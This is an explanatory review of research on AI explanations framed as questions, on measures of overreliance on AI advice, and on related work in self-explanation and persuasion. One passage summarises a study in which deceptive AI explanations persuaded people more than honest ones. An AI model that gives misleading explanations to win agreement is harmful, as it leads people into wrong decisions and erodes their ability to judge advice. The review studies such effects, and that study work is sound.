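# AI explanations framed as questions: do they make people reason more carefully about AI advice?

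## AI advice, overreliance and the two forms of explanation

AI explanations usually state the reasons for a system's advice, but they can also present those reasons as a question that the person has to answer. Researchers are interested in the question form because people often accept AI advice when it is wrong, and stated reasons have done less to prevent this than researchers once hoped. Questions began to look promising after a 2023 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which they helped people spot flawed arguments better than stated reasons did.

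Most of the research concerns decisions in which an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice, as when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis before settling on one. A declarative explanation states the reasons for the recommendation, while a question-form explanation presents the same kind of reasons as a question for the person to answer or think over.

Suppose a local newspaper prints the argument, "Burglaries on Mill Road fell after the council installed speed cameras there, so speed cameras prevent burglary." An AI system that checks arguments gives the verdict "flawed." A declarative explanation would read, "This argument is flawed because burglaries may have fallen across the whole town in the same months, for reasons unrelated to the cameras." A question-form explanation would read, "If burglaries fell across the whole town in the same months, would the fall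 on Mill Road show that the cameras prevented them?"

Both versions rest on the same consideration, the possible fall across the town. The question leaves the last step to the reader, although a leading question like this one gives a strong hint. The question could appear with or without the verdict "flawed". If a designer removes the verdict and also rewrites the reasons, any benefit could come from either change. Clarifying questions, which an assistant asks before answering to find out what the user wants, are different because they contain no reasons for a verdict.

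### Overreliance, underreliance and their measures

In this literature, reliance is a behavior. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still decide that following the advice is best. Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors, which requires judging case by case whether the advice is right.

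The obvious measure is how often people's final answers match right and wrong advice. It has a defect. Someone who agrees with wrong advice may have held the same wrong view beforehand, in which case the AI misled nobody. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then read the advice, then answer again, and they count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree. That gives two shares:

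- Relative AI reliance: of all the wrong first answers that met correct advice, the share that people changed to the correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of all the right first answers that met wrong advice, the share that people kept.

Each share runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both. In the experiment that introduced the measures, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers picked the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw the words that most influenced it. The highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from about 30% to 39%, which was borderline statistically significant, and left relative self-reliance at roughly 70%. Final accuracy was still only 56%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

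The two shares can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people were more likely to switch to right advice when explanations contained examples than when they listed the features behind the verdict. But people given examples were less likely to keep a right first answer than people given no explanation. The margins of error were wide in both comparisons, but the pattern is a reason to report both shares together.

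Studies do not all measure "overreliance" in the same way. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 reported overreliance and ten reported relative AI reliance. Under the older measure, a person overrelies if they start with a wrong answer, receive the same wrong answer from the AI and keep it. Schemmer and colleagues exclude this case because it doesn't show whether the advice had any influence.

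Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice also has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) object in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may cling to their first answer once they have given it. Answering first is also a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before accepting advice. An experiment that measures overreliance this way may therefore find less of it than the same advice would produce in ordinary use.

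### Why less overreliance need not mean better decisions

For tasks with two possible answers, Schoeffer and colleagues break final accuracy into two parts: the cases in which people follow right advice and the cases in which they override wrong advice. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of right advice that people accept, and b the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

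The second term works only when there are two options, because anyone who rejects the wrong one must then choose the right one. With five options, a person could reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong answer.

Take people who accept 95% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. A new interface makes them more careful, so that they accept 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. Overreliance has dropped by a third. What happens to accuracy depends on the AI:

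| AI accuracy (p) | Before: a = 0.95, b = 0.60 | After: a = 0.90, b = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | about 0.92 | 0.885 |

At p = 0.8, the gain on wrong advice (0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04) cancels the loss on right advice (0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04). With a more accurate AI, wrong advice is rarer, so the gain from catching more of it is smaller than the loss from doubting right advice more often. At p = 0.95, people would do even better by accepting every recommendation, which would give them an accuracy of 0.95.

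These people became better at telling good advice from bad. The gap between a and b widened from 0.35 to 0.50, but with a very accurate AI they still made more mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises this by separating two losses, one from following advice at the wrong rate and one from failing to tell good advice from bad. A fall in overreliance alone does not show that either loss shrank.

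Accuracy weights all errors equally, but in some settings one kind does more harm than another. Over 2,000 decisions at p = 0.95, the more careful people avoid 20 wrong acceptances but make 95 more wrong rejections. This reduces total harm only if accepting bad advice is nearly five times as harmful as rejecting good advice. That might be true in screening for a dangerous disease, depending on which way the AI errs, but it seems unlikely in sorting hotel reviews.

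Experiments also show this trade-off, which is common but not inevitable. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that made direct recommendations with AIs in other roles. The devil's advocate role consistently lowered overreliance and raised underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. An analyst role lowered both when the AI performed badly.

### What researchers hoped stated reasons would do

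The case for declarative explanations was sensible. Without an explanation, people have little basis for judging an AI's verdict except the AI's reputation. An explanation lets them check the grounds for the verdict, which should look wrong when the AI is wrong. Early experiments seemed to support this, because people who received explained advice made better decisions than people working alone.

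Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was usually far more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with AI help, while the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that persuaded people to defer to the AI would have raised their scores, whether or not it helped them think.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted passages for the reviews and a short written argument for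 the logic questions.

AI help raised accuracy above what either the people or the AI achieved alone, but explanations did not measurably raise it further. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% with only the confidence score and 88% when the interface also highlighted the words behind the recommendation. Overall accuracy stayed flat because explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and law questions, less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews did not show this drop, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there unaided. Reasons written by a human expert did not significantly improve on the AI's own.

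This seriously weakened the original hope. People seemed to treat the presence of reasons as a cue to agree instead of examining them. But highlighted words explain little, and language models now write fluent paragraphs that cite evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this newer kind of explanation in January 2026. Their 208 participants each saw eight factual claims with an AI verdict on each, and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two underlying documents with a click.

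Participants used wrong verdicts 39% of the time when they had an explanation of the verdict, 32% when they had an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36% when they had neither. The differences were not statistically significant. Participants were somewhat selective, using 73% of the right verdicts overall and 36% of the wrong ones, but explanations did not detectably help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

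The explanations did make people less likely to open all the evidence: 55% to 57% of participants with an explanation did so, compared with 83% of those without one. Some apparently read the explanation instead of the documents it was about. Warren and colleagues are more optimistic than Bansal and colleagues, and suggest that explanations tied closely to evidence may make flawed reasoning easier to catch. That is plausible, but easy access to the documents may have protected all three groups, and in other studies of AI answers few people follow source links.

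A more recent experiment had similar results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points overall. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. A gain can arise without better judgement because, if people follow right and wrong advice more often by the same number of percentage points, accuracy improves whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

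### When an answer is always available

Advice can also affect whether people answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Access to AI cut "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, according to a July 2026 article on the technology news site The Next Web (Constantin, 2026, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*).

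Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose these questions because a language model was likely to invent an answer. In the experiment that produced the 44% and 3% figures, people who consulted the AI received one of three incorrect answers that the researchers had recorded beforehand. The accuracy figures combine the conditions in which participants were not paid for correct answers. Because p was set close to zero, following the AI could hardly do anything but reduce accuracy, so the fall to 9% does not show how AI assistance affects accuracy in general.

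The design isolates deference. Every participant was free to decline to answer, and in the unpaid conditions of the five experiments, participants declined 17% to 44% of the time when no AI was available and 1% to 6% of the time when one was. The number of correct answers also fell when AI was available. Replacing refusals with bad guesses would not by itself have caused that drop, so Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some people gave up answers they knew or could have reached. In the experiment that asked about confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

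Financial incentives helped a little in a later experiment, where participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, with a reminder at every question. They consulted the AI less often, and their accuracy with AI available rose from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% that paid participants managed without it. Refusals to answer rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% for paid participants who had no AI. The pattern was similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results.

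The model had instructions to answer briefly, and the experiments did not compare forms of explanation. They therefore provide evidence about overreliance but do not test whether framing explanations as questions reduces it. The experiments also did not include an AI that was usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their questions on three stronger models, which all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. It is unknown whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as readily with advice from a model that accurate.

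## The 2023 MIT experiment on explanations framed as questions

In an MIT Media Lab experiment reported in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether short arguments on socially divisive topics were logically valid. They compared three conditions: no help, an AI system's reasons given as statements, and those reasons turned into a question.

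Danry and colleagues published the peer-reviewed paper in April 2023 at CHI, the leading academic conference on human-computer interaction. Its abstract lists 204 participants. MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, lists 210 but describes the same conditions and main result. The researchers may have excluded six people from the final analysis, though neither account explains the difference. The technique is called "AI-framed questioning" in the paper and "AI-supported self-explanations" on the project page. The second name includes a theory of why the technique works, which is that people explain the flaw to themselves.

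### The task and the three conditions

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if those premises are false. For example, "All judges are left-handed, and Maria is a judge, so Maria is left-handed" is valid even though not all judges are left-handed. When people care about a conclusion, they find it hard to judge an argument's validity separately from the truth of its claims. They tend to accept weak arguments for conclusions they agree with and find fault with good arguments for conclusions they don't, which psychologists call belief bias. This bias should be stronger on divisive topics than on neutral ones.

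Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, an entry in the company's guidance for designers of AI products, reproduces a screen from the experiment. The statement on it makes a claim and then offers a piece of evidence. The claim is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, and the evidence is that Britain's 2010 Equality Bill "ended up being repealed". The three conditions would treat this statement as follows:

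- **No feedback.** The participant sees only the statement.
- **Causal explanation.** This is the paper's term for a declarative explanation. The AI gives its verdict and the reason for it. An illustrative wording would be, "This is invalid because the failure of one law does not show that every other government measure would fail."
- **AI-framed questioning.** The feedback on the actual screen asks whether, if one British bill did not lead to equality of opportunity, "does it follow that" other government actions cannot achieve it either.

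The question condition showed no verdict, while the declarative condition gave both the reasons and the verdict. Either the question framing or the missing verdict could therefore have produced the result.

Danry and colleagues describe their technique as turning information relevant to the AI's classification into a question. A second example comes from Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!*, a short article for managers. The statement is that violent video games cause aggression, and the evidence given is that one player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. The question is whether one aggressive player means that "anyone who plays a violent video game will be aggressive".

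Both questions first restate the evidence, which is one bill or one person, and then the conclusion, which covers all other government actions or everyone who plays. The reader sees a single case next to a sweeping claim and has to decide whether the case supports the claim. The flaw in both arguments is hasty generalisation, drawing a general conclusion from too few cases, and the questions make it hard to miss.

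The video game question also changes the argument slightly. Violent games could cause aggression without making every player aggressive, just as smoking causes lung cancer without giving it to every smoker. A participant who answers "no" has therefore rejected a stronger claim than the one in the statement. The original argument is still invalid, because one stabbing cannot show what caused it, but the participant may have reached the right answer by rejecting the stronger claim.

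The equality question has a different weakness: it assumes the evidence is true. That premise is false, because the 2010 bill became the Equality Act, which was still in force in Britain when the paper came out. This does not affect the task, since an argument can be invalid whether or not its premises are true. But in ordinary reading, the false premise would matter at least as much as the faulty inference, and the question draws attention away from it.

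The MIT questions are much narrower than the ones teachers often use to start a discussion. *AI as Extraherics* (Yatani, Sramek and Yang, 2024), a paper on AI systems that encourage people to think, suggests asking the reader of a news article how people in other countries might see the story. That question has no correct answer, and an AI could ask it without having found anything wrong with the article. The MIT questions require a system that has already found the weak step in the argument.

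### Results on flawed and valid arguments

Danry and colleagues report in their abstract that people were significantly better at recognising flawed statements when they received questions than when they received declarative explanations or no feedback. The abstract gives no effect size. Business Digest gives figures only for the video game statement. Half of the participants judged it logical, but 70% spotted the flaw when they received the question. It is unclear from the article whether the first group saw a declarative explanation or no feedback.

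A gain of about 20 percentage points would be large, but one statement is weak evidence for it. If the 204 participants formed three equal groups and everyone judged this statement, each group would have 68 people, and the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 16 points. The true gain on this statement could then be as small as 4 points or as large as 36. The statement in the article may also be one on which the question worked unusually well.

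The results for valid statements are just as important, because a person can catch more flawed arguments by becoming more suspicious of all arguments. The abstract and the project page report a gain for flawed statements but give no result for valid ones.

Discernment, the ability to tell sound claims from unsound ones, depends on both kinds. Let h be the share of flawed statements that people call flawed, and f the share of valid statements that they wrongly call flawed. A simple measure is

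discernment = h − f

Suppose that, without questions, people call 50% of flawed statements (h) and 30% of valid statements (f) flawed, and that questions raise h to 70%, as in the video game example. The table shows two possible outcomes for f, using invented figures and assuming equal numbers of valid and flawed statements.

| | h | f | Discernment | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without questions | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
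| With questions, f unchanged | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| With questions, f also rises | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In the second row, people have become better at judging arguments. In the third, they have only become more likely to say "flawed", and their accuracy falls as much on valid statements as it rises on flawed ones. Accuracy on flawed statements alone would not distinguish the two cases, because it rises by 20 points in both.

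The wording of the questions makes the third row a real possibility. The correct answer to both published questions is "no", and a question like "does it follow that...?" often sounds like an objection even when the answer is "yes". A participant could learn to treat every such question as a sign that the statement was flawed, and would then do very well on flawed statements without thinking about any of them. Good results on valid statements would rule this out. The devil's advocate AI in *Beyond Recommender* had a similar problem, since it made people doubt right advice as well as wrong advice.

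According to the project page, questions also increased people's desire to check information against additional sources before making up their minds. This is encouraging because the questions concerned only the inference, as the equality example shows, and a reader who looked up the bill would have discovered that the evidence was false. But people who want to check may not do it, so a firmer test would count the sources they open after reading a question, as Warren and colleagues did for stated explanations.

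A stronger wish for information is also ambiguous. People may have noticed a gap in the argument and wanted to fill it, or the question may have left them unsure of a judgement they could have made from the text alone, since nobody needs another source to see that one stabbing does not prove a general rule. Questionnaire answers would look the same in both cases, but the second would be a problem wherever people have to decide quickly.

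### An AI that was never wrong

The abstract describes the AI in the experiment as "always correct". Researchers often choose this because an AI that made mistakes would add a second source of variation to the comparison. This choice also determines what the experiment can show about reliance.

With p = 1 in Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, accuracy is the share of correct advice that people accept. Participants would have scored 100% by agreeing with every declarative explanation, so every mistake they made after reading one was due to underreliance.

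Questions had an advantage over declarative explanations because people sometimes rejected good advice when the AI stated it outright, and did better when they had to work out the answer from a question. The AI gave no bad advice, so the advantage could not have come from protecting people against it. This result is surprising because the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues on film details found that people gave up their own judgement almost as soon as an AI offered an answer. If the MIT participants had deferred that readily, declarative explanations would have brought them close to a perfect score, and questions could hardly have done better.

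The divisive topics may explain part of the difference. People who already believe that violent games make players aggressive have a reason to reject an AI that calls the argument invalid, since they may hear it as an attack on their belief. If the AI asks a question instead, it doesn't tell them they are wrong, and they can concede that one stabbing proves little and still keep their belief. If so, questions might lose much of their advantage on subjects where people have no stake, such as whether a hotel review is genuine. Judging by its abstract, the experiment did not include a neutral topic for comparison.

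Danry's other work in the same period did involve misleading AI. His master's thesis, *AI Enhanced Reasoning* (June 2023), combined three projects: building AI systems that check logic, testing how easily deceptive AI explanations mislead people, and testing AI-framed questioning. In it, Danry describes the promise of AI support for reasoning and warns about overreliance. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) continued the second project. Participants judged news headlines or trivia items after the AI had labelled each one true or false, with or without an explanation. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones.

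That later experiment had no question condition and tested only stated reasons, from an AI that could deceive. The questions in the 2023 MIT experiment came from an AI that was always right. Neither experiment tested questions from an AI that had misjudged the argument, which is the case that matters most for overreliance. Such a question could be as leading as the ones in the MIT experiment and point the reader towards a flaw that isn't there.

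### How the result has travelled

Danry and colleagues conclude that the AI can become "a critical thinking stimulator rather than an information teller". They present the experiment as an example of "co-reasoning", in which the system contributes to a person's thinking and leaves the conclusion to the person. This is a fair description of the interface, because participants had to supply the last step. It is less clear that it describes how they thought, because the increase in right answers on flawed statements could have come from either deeper thinking or a strong hint.

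Later writers have sometimes applied the result too broadly. Heikkilä, in *A chatbot that asks questions could help you spot when it makes no sense*, presented it as a possible way to deal with chatbots that state falsehoods as facts and reason inconsistently. Business Digest likewise describes the video game statement as AI-generated and tells readers that questions help people pick out illogical AI answers. But the AI that asked the questions was a logic checker that already had the correct classification. An ordinary chatbot usually makes a bad argument because it has not detected the flaw, and one that had detected it could simply correct the argument. The design would better suit a second system that checks the chatbot's output, and its usefulness would then depend on the checker's accuracy.

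Microsoft more cautiously recommends showing questions alongside AI output as a technique that could reduce overreliance. It warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users. The warning is justified because an experiment that includes no wrong advice cannot show that overreliance fell.

Yatani and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that questioning helps people think critically. In one place they describe the AI as asking about "a user's argument", although the participants were judging statements that the MIT researchers had given them. The difference could matter, because a writer who has spent a week on an essay may react differently to a question about its weakest step than a stranger who has just read two sentences of it.

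Their review also shows that the experiment was unusual. They sorted 50 papers from the 2023 and 2024 CHI conferences by how the AI in each encouraged thinking. Only six used questions. Four of those were about education, one was about programming, and the other was the MIT experiment. The systems for decision-making and data analysis all made suggestions or gave explanations.

### From judging arguments to making decisions

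Questions are unusually well suited to helping people judge validity. The statement contains everything the participant needs, so a question that directs them to the right part of it can be enough. Many practical decisions also require facts that the person may not have. Asking a doctor whether a patient's rash fits the suggested diagnosis helps only if the doctor knows what rash to expect. A declarative explanation could supply that fact, but a question that left it out would only show the doctor that something was missing.

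Needless doubt can also lead a loan officer to turn away good customers, and having to answer a question about each application means the officer gets through fewer of them. The MIT result does not show whether catching more flaws would outweigh these drawbacks.

The experiment also took place in a single session. The questions were new to participants, who may have paid more attention to them than they would have after seeing many of them. With longer use, participants could also have come to rely on the questions to find flaws for them. The same research group later ran a month-long study that bears on whether people reason better when they no longer have the AI.

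The experiment's date is another reason for caution. Papers for the 2023 conference were due in September 2022, so the participants probably took part before ChatGPT was released that November. Few of them would have had much experience with an AI that wrote fluent explanations. People who now use one every day may accept stated reasons more readily, or may have less patience with a system that answers with a question. Only a new experiment could show which is true, and no direct replication, with the same task and three conditions, appears to have been published by December 2026.

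## The case that questions make people reason for themselves

The MIT experiment has not been replicated, so the case for questions rests mostly on older psychology research. Researchers have studied students who explain a text to themselves, listeners who hear rhetorical questions in a speech, and people who pause to explain why a headline is true or false. None of this work involved AI advice, but it suggests how a question could make someone think harder.

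If an AI system states the flaw in the Mill Road argument about speed cameras, the reader can agree without checking the reasoning. The system could instead ask what the fall in burglaries there would show if burglaries had fallen across the whole town. To answer, the reader has to imagine Mill Road without the cameras and work out that burglaries would probably have fallen there anyway. The reader may then notice that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

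A reader who skips an AI's question learns less than they would have from a stated reason. Others may not know enough to answer, or may give a bad answer and be satisfied with it. The case for questions therefore needs evidence that people gain more from working out an inference themselves than from reading one.

### Explaining a text to oneself

Self-explanation means working out why something is so instead of being told. Early evidence for its value came from eight college students learning physics from worked examples. The four who later solved more problems had made about 15 explanatory remarks per example, while the other four had made about three. But able students may simply explain more, so *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) tested whether prompting students to explain would help them learn.

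Fourteen eighth-grade pupils read a 101-sentence passage about the human circulatory system, stopping after each sentence to explain aloud what it meant. At 22 points, the experimenter also asked what a particular part of the system was for. Ten other pupils read the passage twice without any prompts.

Test scores rose by 32 percentage points in the prompted group and 22 in the unprompted group. The prompted pupils were also more likely to finish with a fully correct understanding of how blood circulates, in which it passes through the heart twice on each circuit. Eight of the 14 prompted pupils did so, compared with two of the nine unprompted pupils who had not started with that understanding.

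Chi and colleagues think prompts helped because textbooks leave so much out. Their passage gave the purpose of only half of the 22 parts. For example, it said that a wall called the septum divides the heart in two, and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. One pupil added that the septum is there so the blood "doesn't get mixed up". She had to infer that herself, much as a reader of the Mill Road question has to infer the last step.

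The prompted pupils also spent about two hours on the passage, compared with about one hour for the others, so extra study time may explain part of their advantage. The experiment had only 24 pupils, too few to determine whether it did.

Much more evidence comes from a 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, which Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) summarizes for teachers. It combined 69 comparisons covering nearly 6,000 learners. On average, prompts to self-explain raised results by 0.55 standard deviations, enough to place a typical learner above about 70% of those who received no prompts. The advantage was 0.72 standard deviations where the prompted group took longer and 0.41 where both groups took about the same time. That difference could be due to chance, but the 0.41 advantage suggests that extra time doesn't fully explain the benefit.

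The learning studies most relevant to AI advice, and closest to the MIT comparison, compared learners who explained something themselves with learners who read an explanation. Those who explained it themselves did better by 0.35 standard deviations, a modest advantage in favour of questions. Compared with learners who received no extra explanation, the advantage was 0.67 standard deviations. The two figures come from different sets of studies, but they suggest that stated explanations provide perhaps half of the benefit of self-explanation.

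The form of the prompt seems to matter less. Prompts worded as questions had an effect of 0.56, instructions to explain 0.40, and telling learners at the outset to explain as they went along 0.70. Bisra and colleagues found no reliable differences among these formats. If the same holds for AI advice, "Explain how this evidence supports the conclusion" could work as well as a question, because the benefit would come from having to produce an explanation.

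The learning research is hard to apply to the MIT experiment because a reader can answer either of its published questions with a silent "no". Multiple-choice prompts, which also let people pick an answer without composing one, had an effect of 0.24. This was not distinguishable from zero, though it came from just two studies. The learning research therefore supports an AI that asks people for an explanation more strongly than one that asks a leading yes-or-no question.

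Some prompts had learners justify their own choices (0.42), and others had them justify someone else's (0.43). The second kind resembles an AI system giving a verdict and asking the person to work out the reasons. On these figures, people can learn about as much from justifying someone else's decision as from justifying their own, though learning the material is different from judging whether the other person's decision was right.

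Self-explanation can also produce errors. About a quarter of the explanations in the circulation experiment were wrong, yet they did not seem to harm learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that the passage gave pupils a chance to correct them. One boy first believed that blood travels from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. He then read that blood from the lungs returns to the heart, which contradicted this definite belief, and remarked that it must go back there before going anywhere else.

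Someone taking advice from an AI system often has no such passage to read next, so if they answer its question badly, they may act on the bad answer. Self-explanation should therefore help most when correct information soon follows, as in a lesson or a decision with quick feedback, and less when someone makes a single judgement and moves on.

Chi and colleagues also argue that people learn more from explaining small steps than from building a complete account. They describe a pupil who read about blood clots and correctly explained how a cut heals. When asked for his own theory, he said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it. He had learned the textbook account without giving up his old one, because he had never compared them step by step. By this reasoning, a narrow question such as "Does one failed law show that every law would fail?" should work better than a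 broad one such as "Do you find this argument convincing?" The questions in the MIT experiment were narrow in this way.

However, narrow questions can also hinder learning. *Eliciting explanations* (2016), a review of the constraints on self-explanation, describes a growing number of studies in which prompts improved some aspects of learning but reduced others, plausibly because focusing on one part of the material leaves less attention for the rest. The MIT question about the Equality Bill passes over a false premise, so it could draw people's attention away from that premise.

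VanLehn, Jones and Chi (1992), in *A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect*, report that students who explain examples to themselves also judge their own understanding more accurately. People who know when they don't understand something are better able to decide when to defer to an adviser. These students explained things without prompting, though, so the finding doesn't show that an AI system's questions would have the same effect.

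### Rhetorical questions in persuasion

In the learning studies, people were trying to understand correct material. Persuasion research is closer to AI advice because people have to decide whether to accept what they hear. *The Effects of Three Levels of Rhetorical Questions on Information Processing* (Macqueen, 1985) reviews the early experiments. In the first, from 1972, people heard a defence lawyer's closing arguments in a criminal case. Some heard statements such as "But he never used his knife as a weapon before", while others heard the same statements turned into questions. Those who heard questions recommended an average sentence of 2.7 years, compared with 3.8 years for those who heard statements. A follow-up two years later did not reproduce the result.

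Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker (1981) offered an explanation for such mixed findings. They proposed that a rhetorical question changes how much people think about an argument, so its effect on persuasion depends on how good the argument is and how much the person was thinking already. To test this, they had students listen to a radio editorial in favour of a compulsory exam before graduation. The researchers varied whether the proposal mattered to the students personally, whether its arguments were strong or weak, and whether the editorial used only statements or included six rhetorical questions. As Macqueen summarises the results, questions had these effects:

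| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| **Little personal stake** | More persuaded | Less persuaded |
| **High personal stake** | Less persuaded | More persuaded |

Questions made students with little at stake more responsive to the quality of the arguments, which is what a designer of AI advice would want, but they made students with a lot at stake less responsive. Petty and colleagues concluded that the students with a lot at stake were already weighing the arguments and that the questions disrupted their thinking.

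The first row is better evidence of deeper reasoning than a gain on flawed arguments alone would be. The editorial used rhetorical questions the same way whether its arguments were strong or weak, so its questions, unlike MIT's, could not have been a clue to which arguments students should reject.

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, later built a general theory around this idea. They define elaboration as the extent to which a person thinks carefully about information relevant to an issue. People elaborate more when they are motivated to, for example because the issue affects them, and when they are able to, for example because they understand the message and are free from distraction. A question might motivate a bored listener but only distract an attentive one, who is already motivated.

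The timing of the question also seems to matter. Burnkrant and Howard (1984), in *Effects of the Use of Introductory Rhetorical Questions Versus Statements on Information Processing*, used questions to introduce arguments rather than sum them up, and people again weighed the arguments more closely when they received questions. Asking beforehand may give people something to look for and avoid interrupting thoughts they have already begun. An AI system could therefore do better to ask "Is one case enough to show this?" before a person reads the argument.

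The claim that questions distract involved people has weaker support. Macqueen tested it on 86 students at the University of Central Florida, using an editorial with strong arguments for a similar exam. The students who heard the editorial believed the exam would affect them personally. Different groups heard versions with zero, three or six rhetorical questions. If questions disrupt attentive listeners, the version without any should have been the most persuasive and prompted the most thoughts about the message.

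Neither happened. Support for the exam, on a scale from −4 to +4, averaged 1.44 with no questions, 2.51 with three and 1.47 with six, and the three groups did not differ reliably. Students listed an average of about 0.95 relevant thoughts with no questions and 1.81 with six, so questions seem to have made them think more. Macqueen's study was a small master's thesis and did not use exactly the same message as Petty and colleagues, so it does not overturn their result. But designers should not assume that a question will distract every doctor or loan officer who is already paying attention.

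### Pausing to explain a headline

The third kind of evidence comes from a much simpler prompt. Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false can help reduce the sharing of false news*, showed about 500 people true and false headlines and asked how likely they would be to share each one. Before answering, half of them had to explain how they knew that the headline was true or false. This group was less willing than the other to share false headlines, but just as willing to share true ones. The effect was weaker for headlines that people had seen earlier in the experiment.

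People did not become less willing to share true headlines, which is evidence that the prompt did not just make them suspicious of headlines in general. The prompt was the same for every headline, so it gave no clue about which ones were true.

This suggests a more ambitious use of questions than the MIT design. If asking "How do you know this is right?" helped people tell good AI advice from bad, the AI system would not need to find the flaw first. The same question could accompany every recommendation, including those with errors the system had not detected.

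But the study measured willingness to share headlines, not belief in them. People share headlines for many reasons, including to amuse their friends, and may not think about accuracy until someone raises it. The comparison group answered only the question about sharing, so the prompt may have worked by reminding people that truth mattered, without improving their ability to judge it. Someone deciding whether to follow medical advice doesn't need that reminder, so the prompt would help them only if they knew something that could expose an error in the advice.

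### Where the predictions conflict

These findings do not support a general rule that questions help, partly because they differ on what happens when advice is good. In the persuasion experiments, people with little at stake found strong arguments more convincing when they came with questions. If the same is true of AI advice, questions would reduce underreliance as well as overreliance. Fazio's result implies a smaller benefit, since questions would reduce support for bad advice without changing support for good advice. The learning studies do not show which is right, because almost everything students had to explain was correct.

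Findings also differ on who should benefit. In the circulation experiment, pupils with high and low school test scores gained about equally from prompts. Petty and colleagues found that the same questions helped people who had little at stake and harmed those who had a lot. These results are compatible, because ability and involvement are different, but they lead to different designs. If involvement is what matters, an AI system should ask questions of a moderator skimming hundreds of posts, but not of a surgeon who is already thinking hard about an operation.

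The MIT result fits poorly with the persuasion account. The topics were socially divisive, so many participants presumably had strong views about them, yet questions helped. One possible reason is that people can care about violent video games without caring whether a sentence about them is valid. Participants had nothing at stake, such as an exam, and may have read quickly despite their opinions. The questions might also have helped by giving away the flaw, in which case the participants' level of involvement would not matter.

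In the learning research, producing their own reasons improves people's understanding, but persuaders use the same process to change behaviour. In a summary of research for public relations professionals, the IPR Behavioral Insights Research Center recommends open-ended questions as a way to get audiences to come up with their own arguments for a change in behaviour. The technique is effective because people feel less pressure from such messages and are less inclined to argue back, but this also weakens their protection against bad advice.

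Both effects could come from the same process. Suppose an AI system wrongly suggests gout and displays the question, "Which of this patient's symptoms point to gout?" A conscientious doctor will probably find some, and may then be more confident in the wrong diagnosis than if the system had just stated it. Answering "Which symptoms does gout fail to explain?" takes about as much thought but directs the doctor's attention to the error. Whether a question helps people catch bad advice may therefore depend less on how much it makes them think than on whether it prompts them to look for reasons to accept the advice or to reject it.

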